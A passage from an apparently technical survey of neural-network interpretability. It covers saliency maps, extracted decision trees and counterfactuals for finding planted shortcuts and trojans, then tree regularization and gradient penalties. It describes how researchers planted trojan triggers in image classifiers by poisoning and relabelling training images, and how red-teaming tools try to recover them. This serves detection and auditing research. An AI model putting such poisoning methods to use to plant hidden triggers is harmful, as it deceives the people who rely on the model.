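The code raises the score by 4, so every applicant who enters it gets a loan, but nobody in the lender's files has entered it. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.5) without the code, the gradient is (0, 4, 0), which is zero for x3. A tree can agree with the network on every application in the files without testing x3. TREPAN would miss the code too, because it draws values of x3 from those files. For the refused applicant at (0.2, 0.1), the smallest change that flips the decision still raises income and savings to about 0.25, a distance of 0.16. Raising x3 alone would require a change of 0.58.

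A user who already suspects the code can find it with any of the three methods. If the refused applicant enters the code, the gradient becomes (0, 4, 8), and x3 is the brightest feature on the saliency map. A tree will test x3 if enough of the sampled inputs contain the code, and a counterfactual search will find the code if income and savings are held fixed.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

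*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this difference with planted shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognized dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background, and each appeared with only one class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

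To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if this switched more than 85 percent of the images to the shortcut's class, and as sound if no shortcut switched 10 percent or more. They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the picture-similarity measure from the randomization tests. As a rough guide, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, where the "correct map" marks only the shortcut.

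| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: faulty network and correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: sound network and correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: faulty network and sound network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur present: faulty network and correct map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

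An engineer who suspects the tag can look at maps of images that contain it, and these maps match the correct map fairly well. The methods fail on the blur even when the engineer knows about it. They also raise false alarms, because the sound network's maps partly match the tag. For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient map matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's did, with SSIM scores of 0.76 and 0.71. But SSIM gives a perfect score wherever both pictures are uniformly dark, so some of this similarity may come from empty areas.

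The third row represents an engineer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The scores don't establish that for every method, because by their own guide only guided backpropagation's maps looked alike. A stronger reason for their conclusion is that the engineer has no sound network for comparison and would have to recognize from one set of maps that something was wrong.

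Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also found the similarity scores hard to interpret. In their test with simple shapes and a planted stripe, perfect maps scored 1 for matching the stripe and pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed training a classifier to tell from a single map whether a network relies on the shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks, trained the classifier on maps from 70 of each, and tested it on maps from the rest.

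When the shortcut was a small square, the classifier classified 79.9 percent of the maps correctly. For images without the square, its accuracy was 83.7 percent on the class the square had appeared with and 59.0 percent on other classes. So the maps contain traces of the shortcut even when it isn't in the image, though people often cannot see them. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same fault, which an engineer facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

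Adebayo and colleagues studied what people do with explanations by asking 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the predictions. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a user-chosen concept, or from influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

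| Explanation | Sound network, uninformed | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, uninformed | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants with TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad maps made uninformed participants more doubtful of it, but not enough to reject it. They gave the faulty network a 3 and the sound one a 4, while uninformed participants without explanations gave both a 4.

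*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts that nobody planted, using texts in which a cue contradicts the correct label. Suppose a director's name occurs mostly in positive film reviews. If a classifier labels as positive 30 percent of the negative reviews that contain the name, but only 10 percent of those that don't, it may be relying on the name. Other words that tend to accompany the name could also cause the difference, so *UNMASK* then tests the name again on counterfactual texts. The screening needs no saliency map, but it can only test cues already on its list of candidates.

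### Trojans

A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong output when a trigger appears in the input. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the network output "cicada". For each patch trojan, they pasted the patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. On new images, the patches and styles worked 82 to 100 percent of the time, and the objects worked 31 to 43 percent of the time.

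The saliency methods were tested on an easy version of the task, with images that already contained the patch. Each map was scored by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else, and an edge detector was the baseline. Of 16 attribution methods, only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The raw gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not.

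This score can be too low for an accurate map. If the network responded only to a quarter of the patch, such as the eyes of the smiley, a map that marked only that quarter would be exactly right. But with a patch that covers about 8 percent of the image, that map would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the mask.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that synthesize inputs. These tools received no images with the trigger, but started from the class that the trojan produces and constructed images that push the network toward it. Some generate images that maximize the activation of one unit or the class score. Others make adversarial patches, which change the network's output when pasted into many different photographs. These patches are large and visible, unlike most of the adversarial examples discussed so far, because they are optimized to work in many images and positions rather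 than to make the smallest change to one image.

Two of the best tools produce "robust feature-level adversaries". They make patches by adjusting an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patches tend to look like real objects. But a patch that looks like a fork may still fool the network because of a faint pattern that people overlook. To reduce this risk, the tool SNAFUE searches 265,457 natural images for those that activate the network similarly to the synthetic patches, and keeps the ten that fool it best.

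For each tool, 100 people saw ten of its images for every trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. The feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE and one tool that visualizes the class score did best, but none of them led people to the right answer more than half the time. All nine tools failed on the style triggers. The combined images did slightly better than any single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

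Casper and colleagues conclude that the synthesis tools "do more with less". This is reasonable, since the saliency methods struggled even on images that contained the trigger. But the study doesn't show how large the advantage is, because it scored the saliency methods by correlation with a mask and the synthesis tools by people's answers. The synthesis tools also had help, since they were given the class that the trojan produced.

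SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. In a ResNet-18 without trojans, it found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network output "carton". For pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, 963 of the 5,000 best natural patches worked on at least half of the images. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles or traffic signs, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often.

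In a follow-up contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the organizers challenged other researchers to beat the best earlier result, in which people identified 49 percent of the triggers, and to find four more secret triggers. Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a generator fine-tuned to make adversarial patches. Both Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, whose method measures the network's sensitivity to concepts described in words, found all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

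The styles remained hard to find in the contest. Both winning methods compared the tampered network with a clean one, but an engineer whose network picked up a fault by accident during training usually has no clean copy. Planted trojans may also be easier to find than natural faults, because a network tends to learn them as unusually strong associations.

Researchers have also tested counterfactual images on planted shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses these images to correct networks that classify correctly for the wrong reason. In one example, the counterfactual for an image of an ovarian follicle first changed the follicle's size, which should not affect the class. After the correction, it changed the relevant feature, the cells inside the follicle. The paper reports that the correction depends on a good counterfactual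 method, because older methods can favour features that cover few pixels, fail to converge or produce too little variety.

### Predicting a model's outputs

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict what the network will do. Hase and Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates and two networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

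In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Half of the network's outputs in the test material were wrong, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

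Decision Boundary, one of the five methods, produces counterfactual explanations. It samples altered inputs around the original, chooses one that changes the output with the fewest edits, and shows the edits one at a time with the score after each. LIME gives attributions, and Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to keep the output the same. The Prototype method uses a network that compares each input with stored examples, and the Composite method combines the other four. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in participants' accuracy after they saw explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

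| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's on the income data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With so many comparisons, chance alone could produce one significant result. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Decision Boundary on the income data, the plausible range runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15, so a useful benefit is still possible.

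A counterfactual explanation shows that one set of changes flips the output, but not whether a different set would. In one example, the network had classified a review as positive, and Decision Boundary flipped the output by replacing "bittersweet", "form" and "rich" with "sappy", "link" and "unique". Participants then had to predict the output when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

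Faithful attributions don't always help users predict a model's outputs. In simulated user studies, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that faithful attributions captured small local variations in a function but missed the main trend, which users needed to predict new cases. The same local detail helped users check whether a model used a forbidden feature, whose attribution could be as small as 0.05. A gradient map could therefore be useful to an auditor but a poor guide for someone who has to predict the model's outputs.

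Studies with simple controls have been similarly discouraging. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a large experiment that included placebo explanations. They found that real attributions improved people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) planted a misleading colour cue in pictures of abstract animals. Overall, counterfactual images did not help users significantly more than a simple baseline, although they helped more when the bias was strongest.

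### People using decision trees

Bastani and colleagues tested their extracted trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a tree and about another readable model, such as a list of if-then rules. Their tasks included working out counterfactuals and identifying high-risk groups of patients. They did at least as well with the trees, which also had higher fidelity. But the questions tested whether students understood the tree, not whether they could predict the original model's output where the two disagreed. The original models were a random forest and a controller, not neural networks.

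In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's decisions more accurately with a tree than with a text description. Participants in a smaller study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), worked faster with a tree than with a small network and rated the tree easier to use. Neither result shows that trees help people understand a network better than saliency maps or counterfactuals do.

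### Direct comparisons between the methods

A pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) is the closest thing to a direct test of trees against attributions. Unpaid participants saw six LIME explanations of an image classifier's predictions and a single tree of depth 3 that covered all six, in random order. The paper calls the results for the tree promising, but a pilot is weak evidence, and LIME is not a gradient method.

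Hase and Bansal compared attributions with counterfactuals on the same tasks, again using LIME instead of gradients. On the income data, LIME's gain was twice that of Decision Boundary, the counterfactual method, but the results are too uncertain to rank the two. Casper and colleagues tested gradient maps and adversarial patches on the same trojans, but measured their performance differently. No study appears to have directly compared extracted trees with adversarial or counterfactual examples, or tested all three methods on the same task.

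One likely reason is that the methods suit different data. Most research on saliency maps uses photographs, where a tree that tests single pixels would mean little to a reader, while extracted trees work best with a table of named features. Hase and Bansal's income data would suit all three methods. A researcher could plant a shortcut in that data, show separate groups of people a tree, input gradients or the nearest inputs that change the network's prediction, and count how many people in each group find the shortcut without being warned about it.

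## Tree regularization, which trains a network that a small tree can describe

A study like that would compare explanations of a finished network, but Wu and colleagues argue that the difficulty starts during training, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. The result is usually a complicated decision boundary, which a small tree fitted afterward can only oversimplify.

But networks with very different weights can be almost equally accurate, so training might be able to find one that a small tree describes well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced tree regularization to do this. A regularizer is a penalty added to the training objective, and theirs grows with the size of the tree needed to copy the network. They chose trees because they wanted simulability, meaning that a person can work through the calculation themselves. A tree shows both what the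 network uses and how to calculate its output, whereas a list of important features shows only what it uses.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and recommends against using black-box models at all when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation can't agree perfectly with the model, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, so users can't trust the explanation or the model.

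Even a copy that almost always agrees with the original model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

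Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 percent of those inputs, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. When she helped predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

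Rudin's argument about perfect agreement works for the lending network, whose two-test tree grants exactly the same loans and could replace it. It doesn't work for RENTT's 7.6-million-node tree, which reproduces its network's outputs on the data but is too large to read. It also doesn't apply to gradients or counterfactuals, which can describe a model accurately without copying it.

The main reply to Rudin is that many black-box models are already in use, and the people who need to examine them often can't retrain or replace them. ProPublica, for example, couldn't retrain COMPAS. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless the deployer proves that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This might prevent future cases, but it doesn't help a defendant whom a judge has already assessed with COMPAS. Developers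 need post-hoc tools too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organizations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. An imperfect explanation can be good enough for that if it leads the developer to a fault they can confirm on the model.

### Penalizing the average path length

Tree regularization minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

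Σ_n L(y_n, f(x_n; θ)) + λ Ω(θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and biases, L is the error on example n, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Ω(θ), Wu and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record each yes or no.
2. Fit an axis-aligned decision tree to these outputs.
3. Count the tests that each input passes through, and take the average.

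The result is the average path length. In the lending network's tree, the quarter of applicants with an income of 0.25 or less need one test and the others need two, so the average path length is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75.

Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the total number of nodes because it counts the steps a person needs for a typical prediction. A complete tree with 15 tests has an average path length of 4. If the same 15 tests form a chain, and half of the remaining inputs reach a prediction at each test, the average is about 2. But someone who wants to understand the whole model has to read all 15 tests in either case.

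Gradient descent can't minimize the path length directly. It needs to know how the penalty changes when each weight changes slightly, but a slight change usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second small network, with 25 hidden units, to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. If ξ denotes the estimator's own weights, its training minimizes

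Σ_j (Ω(θ_j) − Ω̂(θ_j; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

where Ω̂ is the estimate and each θ_j is a set of weights whose true path length is known. The last term keeps the estimator's weights small. Because the estimate changes smoothly with θ, it has a gradient, which Wu and colleagues use to train the main network.

Each training step supplies only one example for the estimator, which is too few at first. Wu and colleagues add examples from random weights and from separate training runs without the penalty. As the main network changes, they discard old examples and retrain the estimator. A larger estimator with 100 hidden units did worse because it predicted path lengths very accurately for a few steps, then quickly lost accuracy.

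Wu and colleagues also tried to do without an estimator, by testing small perturbations or using gradient-free search methods, but these either took too much computation or tended to get stuck.

### Two artificial tasks

To show the penalty's effect, Wu and colleagues scattered 500 points over a square and labelled those above the parabola y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4 as positive. They flipped 10 percent of the labels near the curve and trained a network on 70 percent of the points. The network had 11,421 parameters, so it could easily fit the flipped labels. They compared tree regularization with two standard penalties on large weights, L1 (the sum of the absolute weights) and L2 (based on their squares).

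Strong L1 and L2 penalties made the boundary a nearly straight line that fitted the parabola badly, while tree regularization produced a few horizontal and vertical steps. Because the network itself learns these steps, the tree can match them, and any loss from this simplification is in the network's accuracy rather than the tree's fidelity.

Wu and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For average path lengths up to 5, the tree-regularized networks had a higher AUC than those trained with L1 or L2.

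The other task used 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. A hidden process with five states generated seven of the features, and an unrelated process generated the other seven as noise. The label was positive when the hidden process was in its first state and the first feature was on. Wu and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory.

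With tree regularization, the network reached an AUC of about 0.9 at an average path length of 10, while L1 and L2 regularization needed a path length of more than 25 to match it. A strong penalty reduced the tree to three tests, and it predicted positive if the first and fourth features were on and the fifth was off. Wu and colleagues call this tree consistent with the true rule, and it did ignore all the noise features. But according to the published probabilities, the fourth feature is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree would miss about half of the positive cases.

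### Sepsis, HIV and speech

Wu and colleagues then used three real datasets. The first has hourly records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the network predicted five outcomes, including death and the need for mechanical ventilation. The second covers 53,236 HIV patients, with 15 outcomes. The third contains recordings of 630 English speakers, and the task was to detect stop consonants such as "b" and "g".

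The paper gives the sepsis split as 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing. The 294 is probably missing its last digit, since a total of 11,786 would require 2,947 test patients.

The table shows how much higher the AUC was with tree regularization than with L1 or L2, for networks with equally long average paths.

| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
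| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking medication as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

Decision trees trained directly on the data did worse than the best networks. For ventilation, their AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.893 for the best GRU without a penalty. For speech, it was 0.867, compared with 0.962. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that simple models usually do as well on data with meaningful features. But she allows for careful preprocessing, and a tree might close some of the gap with added features that summarize the patient's earlier hours.

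A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees said they helped him decide whether to trust the network. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it tested four measures of breathing quality. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, since it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The HIV tree relied on the initial amount of virus and the number of earlier treatments, and the clinical collaborators confirmed that both help predict trouble with taking medication.

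These comments suggest that doctors can read the trees, but they are weak evidence that the trees help doctors understand the network, because nobody asked the doctors to predict its outputs. Wu and colleagues also count trees with an average path length of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand, which seems a high limit for a doctor at a bedside.

With a strong penalty, training tended to produce the same tree each time. On the signal-and-noise task, 7 of 10 runs from different starting weights produced trees with identical structure, and the other 3 used the same features with a few extra branches. The penalty strength λ is 7,000 in the paper's text but 1,000 in a figure caption. With λ at 0.01, the trees varied widely.

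Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues later found, in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), that the estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Repeated runs often ended in different solutions, which they say made tree regularization unreliable.

Training takes longer with tree regularization than with L2. One pass through the speech data took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,117, and one pass through the sepsis data took 2,015 seconds instead of 822. The sepsis time is about 2.5 times as long, although Wu and colleagues say that training takes less than twice as long as with L2. These times include training the estimator. If that happens only once every 25 passes, the average for speech falls to 2,191 seconds per pass.

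### Whether the tree describes the network better

The argument for tree regularization is that a small tree can't describe an ordinary network faithfully, so we would expect high fidelity after training with the penalty. Fidelity ranged from 0.81 for death in hospital to 0.93 for three of the other outcomes. TREPAN's trees had fidelities of 0.86 to 0.96, although they were extracted from networks trained without the penalty.

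The tasks were different, so these figures don't show that the penalty is useless. Fidelity also depends on how common each output is, as it did for the power-grid tree. Settling whether the penalty helps would require comparing networks trained with and without it on the same task, using trees of equal size. None of the three papers on tree regularization by Wu and colleagues reports fidelity for the unpenalized networks.

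Wu and colleagues show that a network can be more accurate for a given tree size. But they measure AUC on the network and path length on the tree. A doctor who works through the tree gets the tree's prediction, and the papers don't report how accurate the tree's predictions are. The comparison with ordinary decision trees is also uneven, because it sets the network's accuracy against theirs. Craven and Shavlik compared the accuracy of their extracted trees with that of trees learned from the data, which is more informative for someone who intends to use the tree.

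A simpler way to get a small tree is to train a smaller network. The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* has results for smaller networks, but the main comparison with L1 and L2 doesn't include them. The path lengths in the table are summed over all the outcomes a network predicts.

| Task | Network | AUC | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, ventilation | 5 units, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |
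| Sepsis, ventilation | 100 units, tree penalty | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Speech | 5 units, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| Speech | 75 units, tree penalty | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| HIV, death | 5 units, no penalty | 0.681 | 58.3 |
| HIV, death | 100 units, tree penalty | 0.818 | 54.1 |

For sepsis and speech, the small network was more accurate than the large penalized one at about the same tree size. For HIV, the large penalized network was much better at predicting death. The penalty is also useful when the tree has to be even smaller. On speech, it reduced the path length to 28.4 with an AUC of 0.900, while even a GRU with a single unit had a path length of 42.6. On sepsis, however, logistic regression predicted ventilation with an AUC of 0.824 at a total path length of 32.5, almost as well as the large penalized network at 48.2.

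Wu and colleagues want the network to disagree with the tree on difficult examples, where a small tree would struggle, so they don't aim for perfect fidelity. That is a reasonable way to keep the network accurate, but a network can be more accurate than its tree only on inputs where the two disagree, so the tree gives the wrong output in exactly the cases that justify using a network. Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong 10 percent of the time applies to these trees as much as to TREPAN's.

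Users can detect this by running both models on each patient, and can ignore the tree when the outputs differ. Even when the outputs match, the reasons may differ, because the published trees appear to test measurements from a single time step, while a GRU also uses information stored from earlier steps.

Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which a GRU corrects the predictions of a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states. For ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, while a GRU alone had an average path length of 60. The two path lengths aren't comparable, because the hybrid's tree describes only the GRU's corrections. A reader would also have to understand the hidden Markov model, which had up to 50 states.

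### A separate tree for each region

A single small tree may be too simple for a varied population. Doctors don't expect the same rules to apply to surgical and cardiac patients, for instance. Wu and colleagues therefore let experts divide the inputs into regions, and then train one network so that a separate small tree describes the network in each region.

Penalizing the sum of the regions' path lengths doesn't work well, because training can lower the sum by giving every input in an easy region the same output while another region stays complicated. Penalizing only the region with the longest path avoids this, but then one region's path length tends to grow while another's shrinks, and then the reverse. Training with this penalty took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties.

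Wu and colleagues solved this with sparsemax, a function that divides the penalty among the few most complex regions. It subtracts a threshold τ from each path length and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1. If three regions have path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, τ is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Training then shortens the paths in the first two regions together, without penalizing the third.

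Each region needs its own estimator, which made the earlier instability worse. Wu and colleagues generated extra training examples by mixing recent sets of weights, which cut the estimators' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They also held the random choices in the tree-fitting software constant and pruned branches that didn't improve the tree. Without pruning, two trees with the same outputs can have different path lengths, and an estimator can't learn to predict the difference.

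One test of the method used an artificial task with five adjoining rectangles, some shifted up and some down. The networks learned from only 250 points, with 5 percent of the labels flipped.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region, summed | 91.7% | 10.1 |
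| One tree per region, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional methods had an advantage here because Wu and colleagues supplied the locations of the rectangles. The method is designed to use such knowledge, so the gain depends on experts knowing the right regions. For four standard datasets, an algorithm chose the regions by grouping similar examples. The regional penalty again gave the most accurate networks at short path lengths, and adding the region number as a feature didn't improve the single-tree method. But Wu and colleagues say that the regions must correspond to categories people understand, and automatically chosen groups might not.

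The intensive-care regions were three levels of organ failure or five kinds of hospital unit, and the HIV regions were four levels of immune function. One intensive-care specialist said that the regions matched how he thinks about patients, confirmed that mental status should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, and suggested new regions. For a high-risk group, one HIV specialist preferred the tree from the regularized network because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus than those of a tree trained directly on the data.

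Fidelity averaged 0.89 across the six datasets, ranging from 0.88 to 0.91. That is about the same as the average for single trees, even though several trees now described each network. The tasks and networks were not all the same, so this doesn't prove that regions fail to improve fidelity. A stronger penalty can bring fidelity close to 1, but the network then loses accuracy. On the standard datasets, such a network performed about as well as separate decision trees trained on each region, which would be simpler to use.

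The regional version is also slower to train. One pass through the intensive-care data took 2.4 seconds with L2 and 6.6 seconds with five regions, plus 39.9 seconds whenever the estimators needed retraining. Retraining can happen less often or in parallel.

### Where the penalty stops working

The estimator takes every weight of the main network as an input, so it grows with the network. Wu and colleagues report that the method scales to GRUs with hundreds of units, which they consider enough for many medical problems. Their 100-unit GRU for sepsis had 41,400 parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, an estimator with 25 hidden units would need 25 billion weights in its first layer alone.

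The input features also have to mean something to the reader. Wu and colleagues mention pixels as an unsolved case, but their speech task has the same problem. Its 26 features are coefficients that summarize the sound spectrum, and few people could judge whether a threshold on one of them is sensible.

The penalty also measures simplicity only on the reference data. It would not remove the secret code from the lending network, because nobody in the lender's files had entered the code. The penalty can also miss rare cases within the data. On the sepsis and HIV data, each leaf had to contain at least 1,000 examples, so the network could apply a special rule to a smaller group without lengthening the tree.

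Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, reused tree regularization as a baseline for a penalty of their own. They object that training two interdependent networks takes a lot of time and careful tuning, which agrees with the instability that Wu and colleagues found. Their alternative needs no estimator because it depends directly on the weights:

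λ₁ Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

W_l contains the weights of layer l, with one column for each unit, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term pushes many weights to zero, as in Moayyedi and Yang's soft trees, so that more units in the first layer act like axis-aligned tests. The second term stops the units from all using the same feature. It is 0 for two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 2 for two units that both have weights (1, 0), although the first term is the same for both pairs.

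Schaaf and colleagues tested this on the parabola and on real datasets with up to 100,000 examples. Unlike the papers on tree regularization, they also measured fidelity for a network trained without any penalty. They report that a tree fitted to an ordinary trained network usually has unsatisfactory fidelity, and that their penalty gave simpler trees with higher fidelity than the other penalties did. The first finding supports Wu and colleagues' reason for changing the network during training. The second suggests that fitting trees during training may be unnecessary, though Schaaf and colleagues were testing their own method.

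## Penalizing gradients during training

Wu and colleagues needed a second network to estimate tree size because a tree doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. An input gradient usually changes smoothly with the weights, so training can penalize it directly. Researchers have used such penalties to train networks to produce a particular kind of saliency map, such as one that leaves the background blank.

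### Marking the inputs that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with an annotator who marks the features that should not affect the output. A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

−Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual prediction error, the second adds up the squared gradients at the marked features, and the third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues don't encourage large gradients at the other features, because a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary.

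With two classes, the gradient in the middle term equals 1 − 2p times the gradient of the score, where p is the probability of yes. For the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5), p is 0.73 and the score's gradient is (0, 4), so marking savings as irrelevant adds a penalty of 3.4λ₁. Marking income as irrelevant adds no penalty, because the score's gradient with respect to income is zero there. The penalty can discourage the use of income only through applicants whose income is below their savings.

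Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image as a decoy. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it was 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the shade was random.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits without decoys | 98% | 96% |
| Digits with decoys, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
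| Digits with decoys, squares marked | not given | about 96% |

The last row is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the square, because it comes from changing the square rather than looking at a map. But the annotator had to know about the square and mark it in every training image. On a simpler set of artificial images, marking 50 examples (0.2 percent of the data) was enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training step included some of them.

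The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose because ordinary validation images would contain the same decoy, so a network that uses it would score better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

They also propose a version for when nobody knows which features to mark. After training a network normally, they mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67 percent of the largest one in that example, then train a new network with a penalty on the marked features' gradients. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. The artificial images could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third, which could use neither, did no better than guessing.

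On the decoy digits, one repetition restored the 96 percent accuracy without any annotation, though some later networks relied on the squares again. Someone still has to choose among the networks, and choosing by accuracy on data with decoys would lead them to the wrong one. The method is most useful when an expert can recognize a bad reason but could not have listed it in advance.

### Penalizing every gradient

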